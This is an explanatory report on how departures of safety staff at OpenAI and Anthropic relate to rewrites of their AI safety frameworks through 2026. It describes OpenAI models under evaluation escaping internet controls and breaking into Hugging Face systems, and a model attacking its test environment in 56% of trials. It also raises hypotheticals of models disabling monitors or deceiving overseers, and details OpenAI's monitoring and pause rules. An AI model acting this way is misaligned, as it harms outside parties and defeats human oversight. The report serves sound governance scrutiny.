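# Safety leadership turnover and changes to AI developers' safety policies

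## Who writes, enforces and can change an AI developer's safety framework?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what protections it will put in place before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. By March 2026, eleven other companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

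Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. Over the same years, people who wrote, applied or oversaw these policies resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work. Whether the staff changes and the rewrites are related depends on how a framework operates and who has power over it.

The frameworks are voluntary. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, but the companies handle their legal duties in separate documents. For instance, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A developer can therefore rewrite its own framework. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling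 Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, though readers easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The main thing holding a developer to its framework is the embarrassment of breaking it in public, along with any checks the company has built into its own procedures.

Most of the substance of a safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), the developer will have stated protections (safeguards) ready, such as a filter against misuse or defenses against theft of the model. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a statement that the company will stop training or deployment if the safeguards are not ready in time.

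OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for a model's hacking ability, "High" and the more severe "Critical". A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a stated goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At High, the main safeguards against misuse have to be ready only by the time of release.

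On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at the Critical level. In tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then concluded that they were sufficient and released the model on September 3, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

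Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the earlier thresholds but lists, for each one, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

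### Four jobs, and who holds them

OpenAI's own people made every judgment in the Astra case. They wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough, and someone else at the company had the power to object. These are four different jobs, and the consequences of losing someone depend on which job they did.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that reviews evidence about risk and advises the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee is part of OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders, elects directors. The table shows who does each of the four jobs and who can amend the policy, according to OpenAI's April 2025 text and Anthropic's July 2026 text.

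| Job or power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the policy | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes |
| Testing models against it | Staff run evaluations and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report |
| Deciding on release | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
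| Overseeing those decisions | The Safety and Security Committee reviews them; the board may reverse them | The board and the Trust receive them, and in some cases must approve the Risk Report |
| Amending the policy | The same leadership decides; the board may reverse the change | The board approves, in consultation with the Trust |

The last row matters most for explaining why a rule was weakened. At both companies, the chief executive helps decide whether a model meets the policy and also helps change the policy. If a safeguard is late and a release is waiting, the executive who ought to hold the release back can also start work on a rule that would allow it. At Anthropic, the board must approve that change. At OpenAI, the change goes ahead unless the board intervenes, which is a weaker check because the change also goes ahead if the board is too busy or badly informed to act.

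OpenAI's advisory group has limited power to resist leadership. Leadership appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), leadership was to consult the board on those appointments, but the 2025 text omits this step.

The same two documents differ on drafting. In 2023 OpenAI gave a named unit, the Preparedness team, the job of running evaluations and maintaining the framework. Any team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording together with the evidence for it and the evidence against it. The 2025 text does not name the Preparedness team, and it has no such rule about evidence, although OpenAI still undertakes to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. (The 2025 text may not last much longer. OpenAI said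 in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

Anthropic concentrates more authority in one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, shares the release decision, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. The board and the Trust have more power in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

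An outsider can't learn from any of this who knows why a clause is worded as it is. The RSP's governance section lists positions and their powers. Karnofsky's part in version 3.0 is public because he wrote about it and Williams and Freund mentioned it, but an engineer who argued successfully for a particular number in 2023 may not be named anywhere.

### What counts as a safety leadership change

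A safety leadership change is any change in who writes, enforces or oversees a framework. This includes resignations, which get the most attention, as well as dismissals, reassignments, new appointments and team reorganizations. Outsiders can have trouble establishing whether a reorganization happened. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

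Reassignments belong on the list because the powers in the table attach to posts. A Responsible Scaling Officer who moves to a research project stays at the company and still knows the reasons behind the policy, but loses authority over the framework, including the vote on the next release, just as they would by resigning. The successor gets that vote and the power to interpret the policy, so the policy can change in practice while its text stays the same.

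A reassignment may also attract less notice than a resignation. Someone who resigns can explain the decision in public and sometimes does, whereas someone who is reassigned still works for the company and has obvious reasons to keep quiet. But a reassigned colleague can still answer questions, so the company may lose less knowledge than it would through a resignation, provided that the successor asks.

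Personnel changes can also strengthen enforcement. A company might appoint a tougher officer, or give a testing team more staff and let it report directly to the board. The definition includes these cases because a count of losses alone could only show decline.

### What counts as a weakening

A revision weakens a framework if it does at least one of four things: removes a commitment, raises the trigger for one, lowers the safeguard it requires, or widens the developer's discretion to depart from it. An invented clause makes the tests easier to apply:

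> If a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to get past its misuse filter.

Changing "we will not release it" to "we recommend that developers not release it" removes the commitment, even if the rest of the wording stays the same. Changing "a known biological weapon" to "a new biological weapon" raises the trigger, because a model needs more ability to help design a new weapon than to explain an existing one. Cutting the 100 hours to ten, or replacing the outside testers with the company's own staff, weakens the safeguard. Adding "unless a competitor has already released a comparable model" gives the company more discretion.

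OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a real clause of that last sort, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make its discretion narrower than in the invented version, but the framework still binds OpenAI less than it would without the clause.

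Discretion is the hardest of the four to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold. It said fixed tests might miss new risks or raise concerns too early. The company gained freedom to choose its evidence, which looks like a weakening, but it also had to argue that the model was safe, which a fixed test had not required. Reasonable people could judge the change to be a weakening or a strengthening overall.

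A change can weaken a commitment without being a mistake. The same revision lengthened one interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly, so the looser commitment may have improved the testing.

Most revisions strengthen some commitments and weaken others, so a single verdict on the whole document isn't useful. Anthropic's version 3.4, a small revision that took effect in July 2026, made five changes. One reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. This weakens the framework because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. The company said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and its workforce is growing. Another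 change requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions in the public version. This strengthens the framework only modestly because Anthropic's previous report had already disclosed its redactions.

A third change concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which is partly about whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company said this brought the wording closer to what it had meant. On the second test, the change raises the threshold, or at least rules out a lower reading of it. It also affects two clauses whose own wording did not change, because they take effect only when a model passes this threshold. One makes outside review of heavily redacted reports mandatory,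 and the other promises to delay development if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the larger rewrite in February 2026 because it dropped the pause commitment, but warmed to it on closer reading because it added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. They still believed the pause commitment had been dropped, but changed how much weight they gave that. Judging a framework clause by clause separates what happened to each commitment from how much it matters.

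Dates alone can't show whether a change in safety leadership is connected to a later weakening of commitments, because almost any departure will come before some revision. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period, and OpenAI's advisory group changes or renews its membership every year by design. The sequence begins to suggest a connection when the person who left had power over the clause that was later weakened and work on the new wording began after the departure.

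The second question is whether knowledge of a policy's purpose left with the people who had it. This could happen even if the text stayed the same and nobody wanted a weaker policy. In the invented clause, the 100 hours might reflect a finding that testers usually broke such filters on the third or fourth day, or somebody might have just picked a round number. A successor who doesn't know which explanation is right has no good way to decide whether ten hours would be enough.

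## Who left or moved at OpenAI before its framework was rewritten in April 2025?

In 2023 OpenAI set up two teams to deal with the dangers of future AI models. Superalignment researched how to control systems much smarter than people, and Preparedness tested models for dangerous abilities. By the time OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework on April 15, 2025, Superalignment no longer existed, and two successive heads of Preparedness had moved to other work. The changes at Preparedness matter more here because that team was responsible for the framework.

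### How the teams lost their leaders

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the first team on July 5, 2023, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling such systems. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but people who spoke to Fortune (2024) said it never kept that promise.

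OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. Its job was "developing and maintaining" a policy on how to test models, protect against their risks and oversee their development. OpenAI published this policy as the Preparedness Framework on December 18, a month after its board had briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Superalignment was only one of several teams that Preparedness would consult about safeguards under the 2023 text, so losing Superalignment meant losing an adviser on the framework.

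On May 14, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike resigned the same week, and by that Friday Superalignment was no longer a separate team. OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganization started before the two exits became public and can't simply have been a response to them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. The dispute was about priorities and computing power, and neither side discussed the wording of the framework.

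Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) listed among the members the heads of preparedness (Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and alignment science (John Schulman). All three had left those posts by the end of November.

Madry was the first. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI moved him in July to a job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work. Less than a week after the decision, Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments. Nobody has shown that the two events were related.

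Reports differed on who took over from Madry. Altman posted that Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, were taking over the team to unify the company's safety work. The Information, which broke the story, said that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work, as Kaur and Biswas noted for Reuters. Both accounts could be true, since a later article, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, described Candela as the new head and Patwardhan as the manager of day-to-day operations. It is still unclear which of the three, if any, maintained the text of the framework.

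Schulman left for Anthropic in August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that by then nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left.

The earliest public sign of a rewrite came in September, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced plans for an "integrated safety and security framework" with clear criteria for launching models, subject to approval by the board's safety committee. The company had already reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to start carrying out the plans. Nine days later, it created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated aim that advanced AI should benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

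Miles Brundage resigned in October after more than six years at OpenAI. He was its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, and he wrote that no leading developer was ready for it. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. The company moved his team's work to other departments. Neither version of the framework mentions his team by name. Weng, one of the two executives Altman had put in charge of Preparedness less than four months earlier, left in November.

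In mid-April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" in late March on a team applying AI to healthcare, and he listed himself as the former head of preparedness. OpenAI had not announced the change. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about it the day after his post, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal had led that group, a rotating position, for two months.

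OpenAI published version 2 of its framework a few hours after Obsolete contacted the company. It didn't write a 21-page policy in that time, so the inquiry could only have affected the timing of the release. Even that is doubtful, since OpenAI released a major model, o3, the next day and had an obvious reason to publish the policy first.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's framework use "high" differently. In 2023 OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories, once without safeguards and once with them. In 2025 it kept only High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon is therefore High under the 2025 version even if it always refuses, whereas under the 2023 version those refusals could lower its score to medium.

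The table compares the most disputed clauses, along with the provisions on the board and on outside audits. It marks a change as weaker if OpenAI committed to less in writing.

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release limits by risk level | OpenAI releases a model only if it scores medium or below with safeguards, and develops it further only at high or below | OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm; a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well | Unclear |
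| Persuasion | One of the four categories; a high score with safeguards blocks release | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse | Weaker |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to conditions | Weaker |
| Testing of fine-tuned models | Tests include versions with extra training for the particular misuse | Tests use a version that rarely refuses; extra training depends on the access OpenAI expects users to have | Weaker |
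| Misalignment during internal use | No specific rule; one sentence asks for evidence that a critical model won't start critical-risk tasks uninstructed | A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Stronger |
| The board's powers | The board may reverse decisions, and receives monthly reports and other documents without asking | The board may still reverse decisions; its committee can demand reports, but OpenAI no longer promises to send them unasked | Weaker |
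| Outside audits | Independent third parties audit the test results | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testing is feasible | Weaker |

The release limits are the hardest to judge. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Version 1 of the framework applied this limit to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model that was dangerous without them. It would check the safeguards by repeating its tests for dangerous abilities on the protected model. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard separately, for instance by measuring how much effort testers need to get past it.

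In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, agreed that testing a protected model is a flawed check. The model may refuse every question in a test and still answer someone who uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But he also pointed out that version 2 doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. Its phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts or once in a hundred. Version 2 has better checks than version 1, but it replaces a definite limit with OpenAI's judgment.

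The new rule on misalignment is an improvement, because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has used it. A model with its own aims might, for example, disable the systems that monitor it. But the rule has a large gap, because it covers models with High hacking ability but not those that reach High for speeding up AI research, which need only security controls. Stein-Perlman also objected to the evidence OpenAI would accept, which includes how models behave in tests or past use. A deceptive model could behave well except in rare cases, so the tests might never catch it.

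In April 2025, OpenAI kept the board's power to reverse a release decision but dropped some of the information directors need to use it. The committee can still ask for reports, but it has to know when to ask. In September 2024, OpenAI had also said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. The April text does not mention delays, although the power to reverse a decision presumably covers them.

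### The dispute over the lost commitments

Removing persuasion drew the most criticism. In version 1, OpenAI set the high level for persuasion at a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", reasoning that such a model could dramatically affect elections. Persuasion had been on the Preparedness team's list since the team was founded. When the team ran a public contest for overlooked risks, roughly 70% of the entrants emphasized the danger of models making malicious people more persuasive.

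OpenAI gave two main reasons for dropping persuasion. It said persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling AI-generated content. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical attack. Stein-Perlman also thought the change was right, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

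Version 1 put tests for deception under persuasion, a category that OpenAI removed in Version 2. Version 2 covers some of this under "Undermining Safeguards", which includes models that deceive their overseers. But that is one of the new research categories, which OpenAI promises to study without setting High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore has a weaker commitment than before on models' ability to mislead the people checking them, even though that ability has little to do with elections.

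The change to testing affected every remaining category, though it looked minor. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training, and a model fine-tuned on biology may show abilities that the ordinary version doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of such models. He also said he was happy overall to see the update, which OpenAI was not strictly required to produce.

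OpenAI aimed to match the test to what an attacker could do. If users can't fine-tune a model, testing a fine-tuned version might exaggerate the danger. This makes sense for ordinary customers, but someone who stole the model could fine-tune it regardless of OpenAI's plans. The 2023 rule covered that case automatically, while the 2025 rule requires OpenAI to rely more on its security.

"Quietly" was a fair description. Version 2 has a log of twelve key changes, including the clause on rivals, the removal of persuasion and a decision to give safety drills less priority. In the log, OpenAI described its new approach to testing as "more detail", without saying that it had narrowed its promise about fine-tuning. The log also omits the outside audits and the old commitment to repeat the tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. A reader who relied on it would have missed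 most of the reductions in testing.

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had already been ignoring its commitments to test fine-tuned models and to have outside audits before it rewrote the framework. He called the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more honest". Stein-Perlman was judging from outside the company, but if he was right, OpenAI's testing may have changed very little in April 2025. The commitments would also have lapsed in practice while Madry and Candela still ran Preparedness, so their departures couldn't explain the lapse.

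Critics and defenders also disagreed about the clause on rivals. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure was what really governed the company's decisions. Stein-Perlman liked the clause because it would require OpenAI to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards and to share information showing that they were still stronger than its rival's. He didn't trust OpenAI to keep them stronger, but preferred a rule that would at least make the change visible.

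Overall, he judged version 2 clearly better than version 1 but still "totally inadequate". The new document has a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together and gives more weight to misalignment, but a company could follow most of it while doing very little. He expected OpenAI to do whatever its leaders wanted in any case, and doubted that the advisory group or the board could successfully object.

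### What the order of events shows

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the revision to lessons from its own testing, from outside experts and from the wider field. According to the framework, OpenAI expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it needed to plan safeguards as well as measure abilities. It was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. More companies were building advanced models, and everyone had more experience with safety frameworks. OpenAI didn't mention staff changes, and there is no reason to expect it would have.

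Some of the new material came from competitors. OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its new paired reports on capabilities and safeguards, and said Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One of those criteria requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is hard to show for harms from persuasion. OpenAI could have borrowed that criterion even if Madry had stayed in charge.

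The sequence fits the idea that departures led to weaker commitments, but only loosely. Every exit and reassignment described above came before version 2. Yet Sutskever, Leike and Brundage had no formal power over the framework, and the announcement of September 2024 shows that OpenAI was planning some kind of new framework before Brundage, Weng and Candela left their posts. (OpenAI has not said whether that plan became version 2. The April text doesn't record the committee approval that OpenAI had promised for the integrated framework.)

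Madry's move is the one most likely to have affected the rewrite. He led the team responsible for the framework, and OpenAI announced its plan to rewrite it about two months after moving him. But nobody has published when work on the new wording began. It might have begun under Madry, and there is no public record of him opposing any of the changes.

Candela left preparedness three weeks before version 2 came out. His departure is weaker evidence that an obstacle was removed than the timing suggests, because OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that he "was really closely involved in preparing the successor to the preparedness framework". If so, he is the only person publicly linked to drafting the weaker clauses, and his departure was also the closest to their publication. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with Candela having supported those clauses or with leadership having overruled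 him.

No one else's part is known in detail. Version 2 names no authors, and the announcement thanks "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers". Agarwal chaired the group that reviews proposed changes, but had done so for only two months, and the framework doesn't name the group's other members. OpenAI published its reasons for version 2 without the opposing evidence that its 2023 rules required teams to submit with any change. If the company followed those rules, it has an internal document that would show who proposed dropping the persuasion category, what the arguments for keeping it were, and whether anyone who had worked on the original category was still at the company to make them.

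## What happened to OpenAI's preparedness team and framework in 2026?

After Candela left preparedness in March 2025, OpenAI went about ten months without a dedicated head for the work. In December it advertised for a Head of Preparedness in its Safety Systems department. The new head would carry out the Preparedness Framework by working out how models might cause harm, testing them, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's own advertisement also mentioned the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Under the framework, the company's leadership still made the final decision on each release.

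On February 3, 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from an AI safety team at Anthropic, had taken the job. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that the advertised salary was up to $555,000 a year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", and Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". The appointment strengthened oversight, at least on paper, because one person was again responsible for the whole subject.

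OpenAI was still able to apply a threshold from its framework while it had no head of preparedness. In June 2025, the company announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is only one case, and an outsider can't tell how well the staff managed it.

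### A second framework, written for regulators

On May 28, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI did not change the text of the Preparedness Framework, but the new document is broader in some ways. It classifies a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets both thresholds far higher.

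The new document also covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI probably added manipulation because of the regulations, since it hadn't changed its mind about how to handle the risk. It set no risk levels, called its approach exploratory, and still preferred watching for misuse after release to testing models beforehand.

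OpenAI also made stricter rules for amending the Frontier Governance Framework. Legal staff oversee the process, and material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. This requirement would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's log of key changes didn't mention that it had dropped its commitment to outside audits. But it applies only to the Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI can still amend the Preparedness Framework without meeting it.

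Most of the new document concerns models that OpenAI has already released. It covers some internal use, where a model might get around human oversight, but contains much less about training. Most of the changes OpenAI had to make in the summer were to training.

### The exits and the disputed end of the team

The May document allows the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness, among others, to propose updates to it. Within about two months, Johannes Heidecke was leaving his post as Head of Safety Systems, and Scandinaro had reportedly moved out of the Head of Preparedness role.

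Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in the week of July 6 that he was leaving, according to a Wired report of July 10 relayed by IT之家's *消息称 OpenAI 安全系统负责人 Johannes Heidecke 即将离职* (2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety with research at the time. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety. OpenAI argued that people need to understand what a model can do to make good safety decisions, and the safety implications to make good research decisions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), which drew on Business Insider.

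Two other exits had less to do with the framework. Josh Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, the ethics chief since August 2025, had left by mid-August, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Neither position is on the May document's list. OpenAI had also closed the Mission Alignment team it created in 2024. CTech gave no exact dates for any of these changes, so its report doesn't establish what came first.

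The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the team's responsibilities had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people for biological risk and for hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

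Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject. The Next Web reported that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and OpenAI's reply did not contradict this. If the report is right, he kept one part of the job Altman had advertised. The two sides disagree about the word "disbanded", though they may be describing the same structure. The word is fair if the specialists now belong to different teams and nobody below Jain is responsible for the whole subject. OpenAI's denial is also reasonable if the same specialists do the same work under one executive.

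The change affected safety leadership whether or not "reorganization" is the right word for it. OpenAI's reply named Jain as head of safety but didn't say who is now Head of Preparedness, which would be more useful to know than which word is right. It also didn't explain how Jain's job relates to Glaese's. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) had reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke's role, yet by August OpenAI had a head of safety again.

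OpenAI has apparently divided up its preparedness work for the second time since early 2025. When Candela's move became public in April 2025, OpenAI said it had spread the work across several teams. Eight months later it advertised for one person to lead it, and less than six months after filling the post it apparently went back to dividing the work.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, CTech reported. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, also called the change streamlining, according to The Next Web. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so saving money is a weak explanation. One anonymous source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough.

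The timing attracted attention because, in July, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on July 5, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). News of the merger between research and safety came out five days later, so OpenAI had probably started planning it before the incident. The decision to divide preparedness work came weeks later and could have been a response to the incident or the next step in the merger.

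### The August slowdown

On August 7, about a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions on its own). It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

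The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. The limit on developing critical models goes back to the 2023 framework, and OpenAI kept a version of it in 2025. OpenAI applied the limit to Astra before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. According to the May document, OpenAI had been cautious in this way before.

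The limit worked despite the turnover in preparedness. Madry, who led the Preparedness team when OpenAI published the limit in 2023, and Candela, the only person publicly linked to drafting version 2, had both left preparedness more than a year earlier. The team's latest head had apparently just moved. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so it might have been a specialist who had been there throughout, Jain, or executives worried about another incident like the Hugging Face one. It is also easier to follow a rule when an accident has made the danger obvious a month earlier.

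Eleven days later, OpenAI went further, saying in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also isolated its research computers more tightly, so that a single break-in would not be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access.

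The biggest change was in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin quoted the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the model that escaped was not monitored this way because the company had underestimated the model. Under the new rule, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, which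 suggests that the change is more than symbolic.

Some of OpenAI's stricter practices followed the reorganization, but others had started earlier. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. By the *Financial Times*' dating, the Preparedness team still existed then. The gap in monitoring had also opened while the team was intact and had a leader. It is therefore hard to attribute either the improvements or the failure that made them necessary to the reorganization.

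OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and cleared Astra for release as a Critical model on September 1. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions at first, and that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

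OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

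These are large improvements, but Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and investigations to catch what the model let through. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify whether one in twelve is acceptable, and Stein-Perlman had criticized version 2 for this kind of vagueness. His doubts about behavioral tests also apply to the traps. Although the framework made OpenAI slow down, OpenAI used its own judgment to decide when it could speed up again.

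### Stricter practices under an old framework

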